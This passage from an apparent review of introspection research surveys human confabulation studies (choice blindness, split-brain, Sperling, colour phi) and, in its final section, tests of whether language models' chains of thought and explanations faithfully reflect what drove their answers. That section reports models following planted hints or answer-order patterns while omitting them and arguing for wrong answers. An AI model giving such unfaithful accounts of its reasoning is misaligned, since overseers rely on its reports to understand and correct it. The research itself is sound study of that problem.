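Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the argument more directly. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre, and the experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person. The experimenters calculated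 each detail's actual effect by comparing ratings from participants who had read it with ratings from those who had not.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, participants and observers were both right, and equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Because both groups were accurate, their agreement does not show how either reached its answers. On the other three ratings, participants agreed closely with observers but not with the facts, which is better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson. Shared theories about what influences people would explain why participants made the same mistakes as strangers, while introspection would not. Nisbett and Wilson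 concluded that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is close to the requirement of privileged access.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares averages for only five details. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistics of several of the experiments. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

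Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was hard to test. Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and they attributed correct reports to people's theories happening to be right, so it was hard to say what result would count against them. Their standard of accuracy was demanding too. A participant who read that the applicant had spilled coffee never saw the version without the spill. To report the spill's effect correctly, she had to know how she would have rated the applicant without it, and she might not have known that even if she had observed her own thoughts perfectly.

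Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of access. For instance, observers may use their own minds as a model of the participant's, as well as applying a cultural theory. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the position bias if they had enough information to imagine the situation properly. If predictions made this way match the participants' reports, the match doesn't show that either group relied on a theory.

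### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

A patient known as P.S. provides a clearer case of an ungrounded reason, because the part of his brain that produced the reason had no access to the real one. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described his case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978).

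Each hemisphere of the brain receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech. Gazzaniga and LeDoux had P.S. look at a central point and briefly flashed a picture on each side of it, so that his left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. They then asked him to choose related pictures from a set of cards that both hemispheres could see. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

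When they asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". He stated this as fact. His left hemisphere had seen the claw, the chicken and the shovel but not the snow, so it explained the left hand's choice from what it had seen.

His answer was half right. His speaking hemisphere had access to the reason he chose the chicken but not the reason he chose the shovel, yet he explained both choices in the same sentence, apparently with the same confidence. If he had any internal signal that a reason was missing, it did not stop him from supplying one.

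The case shows that the system that produces explanations can do so without access to the cause. It does not show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected, because surgery had cut the normal route by which the snow scene could have reached speech.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking and word-pair experiments could not show that any particular person's explanation was wrong, and the split-brain case concerned one unusual patient. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to observe ordinary people giving reasons for something they had not done, an effect they called choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article had never started a research programme, although it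 was perhaps the most cited article in the recent study of consciousness. They presented choice blindness as that programme.

The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

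Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps as they happened. The figure rose to at most 26% when counting everyone who later said they had suspected something and could pick out a swapped face. Some pairs of faces looked much less alike than others, but this made no difference to the detection rate. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even when the faces were dissimilar, they noticed no more than 27% as they happened.

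In an earlier computer version with men's faces, the experimenters tracked participants' eyes and confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. The total detection rate was 37%. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

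The reasons people gave for the swapped faces are more relevant here than the detection rate. Some of these reasons must have been false. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair, a feature of the photograph now in his hand. Other participants described the face they had originally chosen. For example, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, they said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as a nice face, could have applied to either photograph.

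A reason that fits only the new photograph depends on what the participant is looking at now, so it is not evidence of why they chose the other one. Nothing in the photograph they are holding suggests the remark about the smile, so that remark most likely came from a memory of the original choice. Similarly, a language model's account of an answer someone else prefilled is most informative when it contradicts what the visible evidence suggests.

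Johansson and colleagues had independent raters compare the reasons people gave for swapped choices with those for real ones, without knowing which were which. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, and the reasons were about equally long. People questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those reports. The certainty and detail of a reason therefore did not indicate whether the person had actually made the choice they were explaining.

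Johansson and colleagues raise a radical reading, on which these similarities also cast doubt on the reasons people gave for their real choices. But the similarities don't establish that those reasons were ungrounded, because someone who remembers why they liked a face can sound like someone who is describing the face in front of them. The experimenters also had no independent record of why anyone chose a face, so they could identify some false reasons after a swap but could not check the reasons given for real choices.

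When the experimenters described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed no swap, 84% of them said they would have noticed one. A person's assurance that they would know if their explanation were wrong is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

### When people's reports are more reliable

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their experiments did not show that people could never be accurate. They wrote that showing this would require experimenters to interrupt a process as it happened, tell people in advance to attend to their thinking, or coach them in introspection. They considered such procedures theoretically interesting but remote from ordinary life. Much of the later work that is more favourable to self-reports uses one of these procedures.

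The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained when to trust people's reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later in a book, *Protocol Analysis*. They held that people can report information they were attending to if it is still in memory, and most easily if it was already in words. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "720" and then "144" as they reach these partial results, because they are already holding each number in mind as words in order to add them. People describing an image must first put it into words, and to explain their motives they must think further, which may produce something that was not there before.

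This account predicts many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson found. A shopper choosing stockings has no reason to consider their position. The word "Tide" may come to mind in one quick step, with no intermediate steps to report. When interviewers ask people why they responded as they did, they have to infer an answer.

An experiment by Norman Maier in 1931 fits the same account. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed a cord into motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord. All of them said that the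 useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had. They knew that they had seen both hints, but they could not report how a hint had led them to the idea.

A psychology professor among the participants recalled imagining monkeys swinging from trees as the solution came to him. On Ericsson and Simon's account, this report deserves more trust than an explanation of where the idea came from, because it describes what he had just been attending to. But a prompt report can still be wrong. Psychologists who checked retrospective accounts of laboratory tasks against other records have found substantial forgetting and invention.

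Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant recall and describe the moment of choosing. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with roughly 20% in the original experiment, according to the paper. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

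The increase is large, but it may have a simpler explanation. Discussing a choice at length with an interviewer makes it easier to remember which face one chose, and it may suggest that something about the choice deserves attention. Either could help people notice a swap without improving their knowledge of why they preferred the original face. The result is good evidence that the original choice left traces in memory that participants in the standard experiment failed to use, but it does not show whether the reasons given by the people interviewed were correct.

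*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reports with an estimate of what had driven their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described both options by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The experimenters told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature.

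The simplest model of such a choice gives each option a value:

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's score on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives to that feature. Suppose one home scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. A person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2 values the first home at 0.64 and the second at 0.48, so they choose the first. With the weights reversed, they would choose the second. From 100 varied choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit what the person did.

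Many people simplify the problem, for instance by looking at one decisive feature or by weighting all the features they consider equally. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full formula. Morris and colleagues also fitted several simpler methods and found that only 40% of participants used the full formula. A person's report can therefore look inaccurate when the experimenter has fitted the wrong model.

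For the average participant, the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. Excluding people who had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

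Unlike Nisbett and Bellows, Morris and colleagues found that observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. The observers were new participants who saw all of another person's choices, which gave them far more information than a summary of a job application. They were paid according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The correlations were still higher for the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, doing better than observers is evidence of awareness.

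The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, at 0.32 on average.

But people can report their own weights more accurately than an observer without having observed their own decisions. Someone who knows that she hates traffic could report a high weight for it without recalling any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers were also no more accurate when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. A better test would be to change how someone weighs the features in a way they could not predict, and see whether they can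 report the change. Researchers have since done this with language models.

The experiment also made accurate reports easier than they often are outside the laboratory. Participants saw each feature named in a table, so the influences on their choices were already in words and in front of them. These conditions are close to Ericsson and Simon's ideal. In the stockings experiment, participants had no such list naming position as a feature.

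Farber (2026), in a student thesis, reports limited awareness among 471 people choosing between foods that varied on nine features. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices to measure one person's weights accurately, and settled on 100. Errors in the fitted weights would make even a perfectly self-aware participant look mistaken, so Farber's result is weak evidence against theirs.

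### The task, the delay and the question

People can give ungrounded reasons without noticing, but none of these experiments measures how often they do so in general. Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, and Morris and colleagues chose one in which the influences were explicit. The rate can vary even within one experiment. Nisbett and Wilson showed some students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, and showed others the same documentary out of focus. Neither distraction affected the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, compared with 27% of those who watched the blurred picture.

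Delay should make Wundt's two errors, forgetting and false association, more common. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped after a longer wait, and most of their participants answered within seconds or minutes.

A 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman suggests that a change of mind can also distort a report of an earlier opinion. They asked high-school students for their views on transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, the students discussed the policy in a group with a well-prepared confederate who argued against their views. Most of those who had supported the policy now opposed it. When asked to recall their first answers, the original supporters remembered having been against it on average, although they knew that the experimenters had the answers and would check. Students who had not taken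 part in such a discussion remembered their earlier views accurately, which suggests that the change of opinion caused the error, and not just the passage of time. Nisbett and Wilson generally trusted people to know their own opinions, but that trust applies to current opinions.

The wording of the question can change the result as much as the task does. After the choice-blindness experiment, Johansson and colleagues first asked participants what they thought of it and whether they found anything odd. If they had stopped there, they would have recorded only one detection beyond those participants made at the time. They found the others by asking more specific questions and letting people look through the photographs again.

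Specific questions can also create false reports. When the experimenters asked the students in the word-pair experiment directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of how many the pairs had really influenced. For some target words, no students reported an influence, but for another, the reports came to 244% of the estimate, so more than half of them were probably false.

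## Experiments on people's reports of what they had perceived or decided

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's explanations more than their reports of what was in their minds. These reports are easier to get right because the person doesn't have to identify a cause. But they can still leave out something the person represented at the time, or add something that came later.

### Letters that people saw but could not name

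People who glimpse a card full of letters can name four or five but insist that they saw more. Sperling (1960) pointed out in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* that asking "What did you see?" requires them to report both what they remember and what they have forgotten.

Sperling, a psychologist, showed five observers cards of letters for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to write down every letter. They got about 4.3 right on average. On cards with five or more letters, the average hardly depended on how many there were, and showing a card for half a second did not raise it. The limit was apparently how many letters people could remember long enough to write down.

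To find out what else had been available, he borrowed the logic of a school examination, which samples a few topics to estimate how much a student knows. The cards for this test had three rows of four letters and digits. As each card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone told the observer which row to write down. The tone was random and came too late for the observer to look at one row only, so the score on that row was a fair sample of the whole card:

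$$\text{symbols available}=\text{average correct in the chosen row}\times\text{number of rows}$$

Observers got about three of the four symbols right, whichever row the tone indicated. Multiplying by the three rows gives an average of 9.1 symbols available out of 12, more than twice as many as they could list. When the tone came a second late, accuracy fell to 38%, or about 4.6 symbols, close to the number they could list without a tone.

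If the 4.3 symbols that people listed were among the 9.1 available, then 4.8 of the 7.7 they left out (62%) had been available too. An omitted symbol was therefore more likely than not to have been available to read when the card disappeared.

A letter could count as "available" even if the observer had not yet identified it. Sperling eventually told observers not to read the card until they heard the tone, so the other rows may have survived only as shapes. An observer could have represented the shape of a K without yet representing it as the letter K.

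The method also depends on people giving each row equal attention. One of Sperling's observers, a faculty member, said that when the tone came more than 0.15 seconds late, he stopped attending equally to the two rows of an eight-letter card and guessed which one he would need. His errors fit this report. He made 19 in the top row and 21 in the bottom row at short delays, and 4 and 26 at longer delays. Other observers tried to prepare equally for every row and realised only after the tone that they had favoured one.

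### Cues that arrive after the stimulus has gone

Sperling's tone picked out part of a display that people already said they had seen. A late cue can also affect whether people say they saw anything. In 2013 the neuroscientist Claire Sergent and colleagues briefly showed people a single, barely visible patch of stripes. Drawing attention to the patch's location up to 400 milliseconds after it had vanished made people better at judging the tilt of the stripes and led them to rate the patch as more visible.

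A cue to a location gives no information about tilt, so some trace of the stripes must have lasted until the cue arrived. People may have already seen the patch, and the cue strengthened a fading memory of it. It is also possible that the patch registered without their seeing it, and the cue brought it to awareness.

Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tried to separate these possibilities by having people reproduce the tilt. They analysed the errors with a mixture model, which treats some answers as pure guesses and the rest as more or less precise. In its simplest form, the probability of an error of $e$ degrees is

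$$p(e)=(1-g)\,f_\sigma(e)+\frac{g}{180}$$

Here $g$ is the proportion of guesses, which are equally likely to fall anywhere in the 180 degrees of possible tilt. The other answers follow $f_\sigma$, a bell-shaped curve centered on the correct tilt, with a width $\sigma$ that reflects their imprecision. A cue that only sharpened a memory should reduce $\sigma$, but the late cues worked overwhelmingly by reducing $g$. Thibault and colleagues take this as a sign that people consciously saw patches they would otherwise have missed.

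However, someone who saw the patch and then forgot it completely would also have to guess, and a memory that fades gradually can produce errors so scattered that the model classifies them as guesses. The fitted $g$ can therefore include patches that people saw.

Later experiments have confirmed that late cues help but have not settled how. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that the cues helped more with fainter targets and concluded that perception and memory are continuous. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* reports that a sound can serve as the late cue. The researchers had expected the sound to slow people's responses by starting conscious processing late, but sounds from the target's location made responses faster.

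These results complicate the idea that a later report is right or wrong about some fixed earlier content. A person might say after a late cue, "I saw stripes tilted to the left." Without the cue, the same person might have said that they saw nothing, even though their brain would have been in the same state until the cue came. If the cue kept a memory from being lost, the person had seen the stripes with or without it. If the cue produced the awareness, what they "saw at the time" was still undecided a third of a second after the stripes had gone. On both views, the brain held information about the tilt before the cue, and the report is good evidence of that.

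### Choices that people date too early

*A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (2016), by the psychologists Adam Bear and Paul Bloom, describes reports that seem to add something to what participants had decided earlier. Participants saw five white circles and quickly chose one in their heads. After a delay of 50 milliseconds to one second, a randomly selected circle turned red. Participants then said whether they had chosen that circle, chosen another, or run out of time.

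Because the red circle was selected at random, people who had really finished choosing before it turned red should have matched it 20% of the time. In Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, Bear writes that participants reported a match over 30% of the time when the circle turned red especially quickly, and about 20% of the time when the delay was long. A wish to look successful would have raised the rate at every delay. At 30%, a third of the reported matches are in excess of chance. At short delays, participants were apparently influenced by the red circle while believing that they had already chosen.

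Here people may be wrong that they had completed a choice at all, whereas in choice blindness they can be right that they made a choice but wrong about which one.

The surplus could instead have arisen because Bear and Bloom left out the trials on which people said they had run out of time. Suppose that everyone finishes choosing on 100 fast trials, with 20 matches and 80 misses. If people say they ran out of time on 35 of the misses, the match rate rises from 20% to 31% (20 of the remaining 65 trials), even though nobody's choice or memory has changed.

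An experiment by Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, counts against this explanation. They showed 25 students two white circles, then simultaneously turned one red and the other a different colour. At the shortest delay, the students said they had run out of time on 38% of trials, so many of these reports could have been excuses. Yet the students did not say they had chosen the red circle more often at short delays than at long ones.

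Shen and colleagues attribute the original effect to attention. When only one circle changes, it attracts attention and can sway a choice still in progress. In a second experiment, both circles changed and a pair of white bars briefly marked one of them. The bias returned when the bars marked the red circle, but not when they marked the other. This account explains the reports but still implies that they were mistaken, since people believed they had already chosen when the colour changed.

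Attention might also affect memory, as Bear and Bloom noted. Participants may have finished choosing but not yet firmly stored the choice, and the red circle may then have altered their memory of it. The experiments with two circles don't rule this out, because a sudden change could disturb a fragile memory as easily as an unfinished choice.

Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono (2019), in *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task*, found a similar bias at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, but not at 17. They also found that people were more inclined to claim they had chosen a circle in time when the delay was 167 milliseconds or less. Short delays may therefore distort people's sense of whether they had decided, as well as what they had decided.

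These errors are a fraction of a second long, and reports of when a decision happened can otherwise be quite informative. In another experiment, five people judged the direction of a moving display and then set a clock to the moment they felt they had decided. Given only those times, a standard model of decision-making predicted how accurately four of the five would judge the direction.

### A spot that changes colour on the way

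It is unclear whether Bear and Bloom's participants chose late or misremembered an earlier choice, and a well-known experiment on perception raises a similar doubt. In 1976 the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot and, 200 milliseconds after it appeared, a green spot a short distance away. People saw a single spot that moved across and turned from red to green about halfway, and they could mark where the colour had changed when asked. But the brain had no information that the spot would turn green until the green light reached the eye, by which time the spot had supposedly already changed colour.

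Dennett and Kinsbourne's *Time and the Observer* (1992) sets out two readings of this illusion, known as colour phi. On the Orwellian reading, named after the ministry that rewrites history in *1984*, people are first conscious of a red spot and then of a green one, with no movement between them. A fraction of a second later, the brain replaces the memory of this experience with a memory of a moving spot, which people sincerely report. On the Stalinesque reading, named after show trials, the brain delays awareness of the red spot until it has processed the green one, and adds the movement before anything becomes conscious. People then accurately remember experiencing movement, although nothing moved.

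A simple button-press test would not decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque readings. People could be asked to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. If consciousness waits for the green spot, as the Stalinesque reading holds, they should press later than usual. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that they would press just as fast as for a red spot alone, which seems to favor the Orwellian reading. But the Stalinesque theorist can reply that the brain detected the red spot and started the button press unconsciously, before the edited experience was ready.

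When a second shape follows a first one closely enough, people deny having seen the first, yet they guess better than chance whether it was there. One explanation is that the first shape affected them unconsciously, and the other is that they saw it and forgot it. Any other behaviour can be explained in the same two ways. Introspection doesn't help either, because an experience constructed late and a memory rewritten early would seem the same to the person afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the two theories differ only in words, but they do not extend this to longer intervals. If someone on Monday remembers a woman in a hat who was not at Sunday's party, the memory is false, and she was not part of Sunday's experience.

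### Whether brain recordings could decide

A sufficiently good recording could show when the brain registered red, when it registered green, and when it first represented a moving spot. The two sides would agree on all of this but disagree about which of these events came before the experience and which came after. Answering that from a recording requires already knowing which brain activity marks the moment of experience.

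Estimates of when a stimulus becomes conscious differ enough to affect whether the later report counts as Orwellian. In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo argue that conscious perception can emerge around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus. People would then be conscious of the red spot just as the green one appeared, too soon for the green to have influenced the experience, and the later report would be Orwellian. If perception instead took 350 to 450 milliseconds to become conscious, as a rival proposal holds, the brain would have time to add the movement before the experience. In *On the speed of conscious perception*, Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams call that proposal premature and consider the speed unresolved.

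The slow estimate cannot settle the dispute anyway, because it relies heavily on illusions of this kind. It treats people as not yet conscious of a stimulus if a later event can still change what they report seeing, which assumes the Stalinesque reading. On the Orwellian reading, they had been conscious of the stimulus, and the later event changed their memory of it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne have a deeper reason for doubting that recordings could help. They deny that the brain has a single place or moment at which contents become conscious. Different areas determine colour, shape and movement at different times, and a person may give different accounts depending on when they are asked. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there is no fact about whether the editing happened before or after the contents became conscious.

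Their claim that no imaginable data could decide between the readings seems too strong, because a theory of consciousness that was well supported by other evidence might favour one of them, though no theory is that well supported yet.

Which reading is right matters less for the question of what a person represented, because on both readings the brain registered red, then green, and only then represented a spot changing colour on the way. The person's report gives the order in which the events seemed to happen, which need not be the order in which the brain represented them. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to dated letters in the British Empire. A commander in Calcutta might hear of the Battle of New Orleans before he heard of the peace treaty signed two weeks earlier, but he could tell from the dates which came first.

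An early response can also reflect information that is no longer available for a later one. In 1999 the psychologists Lachter and Durgin found that people forced to answer quickly were much better than people who answered slowly at detecting a shape that a second shape normally hides. The information was briefly usable, whether or not they were conscious of it. With a language model, researchers can also alter a stored state after the original processing is over, so they know they have changed the stored state and not the processing.

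### Checking reports of thoughts against brain scans

Sperling could check people's reports against the letters on the card. Nobody has such a record of an ordinary passing thought, so in his beeper method, descriptive experience sampling, Hurlburt tries to compensate by training people beforehand and questioning them carefully afterwards.

*Investigating Multiple Streams of Consciousness* describes how to collect such reports in a brain scanner. Each participant practises for four days in everyday surroundings, then spends nine 25-minute sessions lying in the scanner with their eyes open. Four beeps sound at unpredictable times in each session, giving 36 moments per person. Two or more interviewers question the participant straight afterwards, and one of them writes a description of each moment for the others to challenge.

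Participants are trained because untrained answers may reflect what people believe about their minds in general. According to *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, many people think that they talk to themselves a great deal and often report inner speech when a beep sounds. When they examine their sampled moments more carefully, some find that they rarely or never do it. Like the shopper who cites the knit of the stockings, they had answered from a general theory, but they used it to report a thought instead of a reason.

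*Inner experience in the scanner* (Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2014) compared such reports with one participant's brain activity over nine sessions. When the interviews indicated inner speaking, the scans reliably showed activity in classic speech areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus. The scans also supported the participant's distinction between speaking inwardly and hearing a voice inwardly.

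The scanner recorded the activity before the interview, so its agreement with the reports is evidence that the reports depended on what had happened earlier. But this evidence comes from one trained participant, and Kühn and colleagues present it as a proof of principle. It also supports only what she reported about the kind of experience she had. If she said she had been silently saying "I must buy milk", activity in a speech area would fit those words no better than any others.

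*What goes on in the resting-state?* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to five people and found that each person's experiences and brain activity were largely consistent over time. Consistency is weaker evidence that the reports are accurate than a match with the scans, because a person with a fixed false belief about their own thinking would also give consistent reports.

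Hurlburt and his collaborators acknowledge in *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?* (2017) that there is no generally accepted way to establish that such a description is faithful. One test they propose is whether brain activity differs between kinds of reported experience. In a commentary on that paper, McKelvie (2018) objects that "apprehend" covers both having an experience and reporting it later. The reports are meant to be faithful to the original experience, but the participant still has to remember it and put it into words.

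## Checking a model's explanations against its behaviour

An experimenter can restart a conversation with a language model from the same point as often as needed, change one sentence, and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists cannot do this with people. The experimenter can then catch some false explanations without looking inside the model. If changing a sentence changes the answer, but the model's explanation never mentions that sentence, the explanation has left out a cause.

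### Text written before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can help produce the answer. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have done so. If the chain of thought is still in the conversation, the later explanation may just repeat it. But *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard chat interfaces discard it between turns, so a model asked how it got an answer may no longer be able to read the reasoning it wrote.

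Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affected an answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning missing, the reasoning probably contributed little. Researchers can't test a later explanation this way, because the model has already given its answer.

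Research on "faithfulness" covers both kinds of text, and a result for one need not hold for the other.

### Planting a hint

Many tests of chains of thought use a planted hint. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks the question again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option and counts how often its chain of thought mentions the hint.

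Suppose a model answers 100 questions without choosing C, then switches to C on 30 of them when the hint is added. If 12 of those 30 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 40%. Some of the switches may be unrelated to the hint, because a model's output is partly random. If asking again without the hint would have produced five switches to C, the hint caused only about 25, and the rate among those could be as high as 48%.

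Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. As Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position on the next question, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models still argued for that answer in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

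In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Lie to Me* reports higher figures for 12 models, which acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 39.7 to 89.9% of hint-driven answers, depending on the model, with an average of 69.7%.

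The increase doesn't show that models became more candid. The experiments used different models, and the rates in *Lie to Me* depend on the method used to grade the reasoning. For instance, if a model writes "the note says C, but let me check" and then arrives at C, a grader has to decide whether that counts as admitting the note's influence.

A chain of thought that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the written reasoning may still have helped produce the answer. A hint towards C may lead a model to write a slanted argument for C, and that argument may then lead it to answer C. Every step would have contributed to the answer, although the reader would never learn why the argument favoured C.

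Eftekharizadeh tested explanations that models gave after answering, and in three of four models the explanations almost never mentioned the expert's opinion. The timing may partly explain why they did worse than these chains of thought, but the models and cues also differed.

Hint tests are also becoming harder to run. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that planted cues sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Results with hints also may not carry over to other settings. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts found in 2026 that a method that gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting gained only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

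Researchers have found similar failures without planting anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to a question and its reverse. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes to the reverse and give different grounds for each answer. At least one of the arguments must be bad, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful on the whole, but not entirely.

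They also found cases where the written steps could not have led to the answer. In one example, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, so the 13 came from somewhere other than the text.

### When a task needs the written steps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to this line of work in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite such "unfaithfulness". How informative they are depends largely on whether the task needs the reasoning text. A model can follow a hint towards option C without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising that the text often omits the hint. But a model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each word, so a long calculation with more successive steps than the layers can handle forces it to write intermediate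 results and read them back.

For such a problem, some of the processing happens in the chain of thought. An investigator who wants to know whether a model used a particular intermediate result can look for it in the text, then alter it and see whether the answer changes to match. Altering the result is necessary because a model may write a result and not use it, as it did with the 16 in the triangle example.

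This defence applies to the steps a model needs to write, so it does not undermine the hint results. A chain of thought can contain every step of a calculation and still omit why the model chose that calculation. The defence also gives little reason to trust explanations requested after the answer, since the model produced the answer without them.

### Forecasting answers to altered questions

A hint test examines one influence that the experimenter chose in advance. A prediction test measures whether an explanation helps a reader forecast what the model will do in other cases. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

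Mayne and colleagues ran such a test on 18 models. Each model received a short description, such as one of a patient with chest pain or an employee who might resign, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to another case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. They predicted it once from the original case and answer alone, and once with the explanation added.

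Because forecasts that are already good leave little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from every model raised accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points that removed between 11 and 37% of the errors.

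No explanation could have made the forecasts perfect, because models are somewhat inconsistent. A forecaster who knew the open model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%. With the model's explanations, the gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

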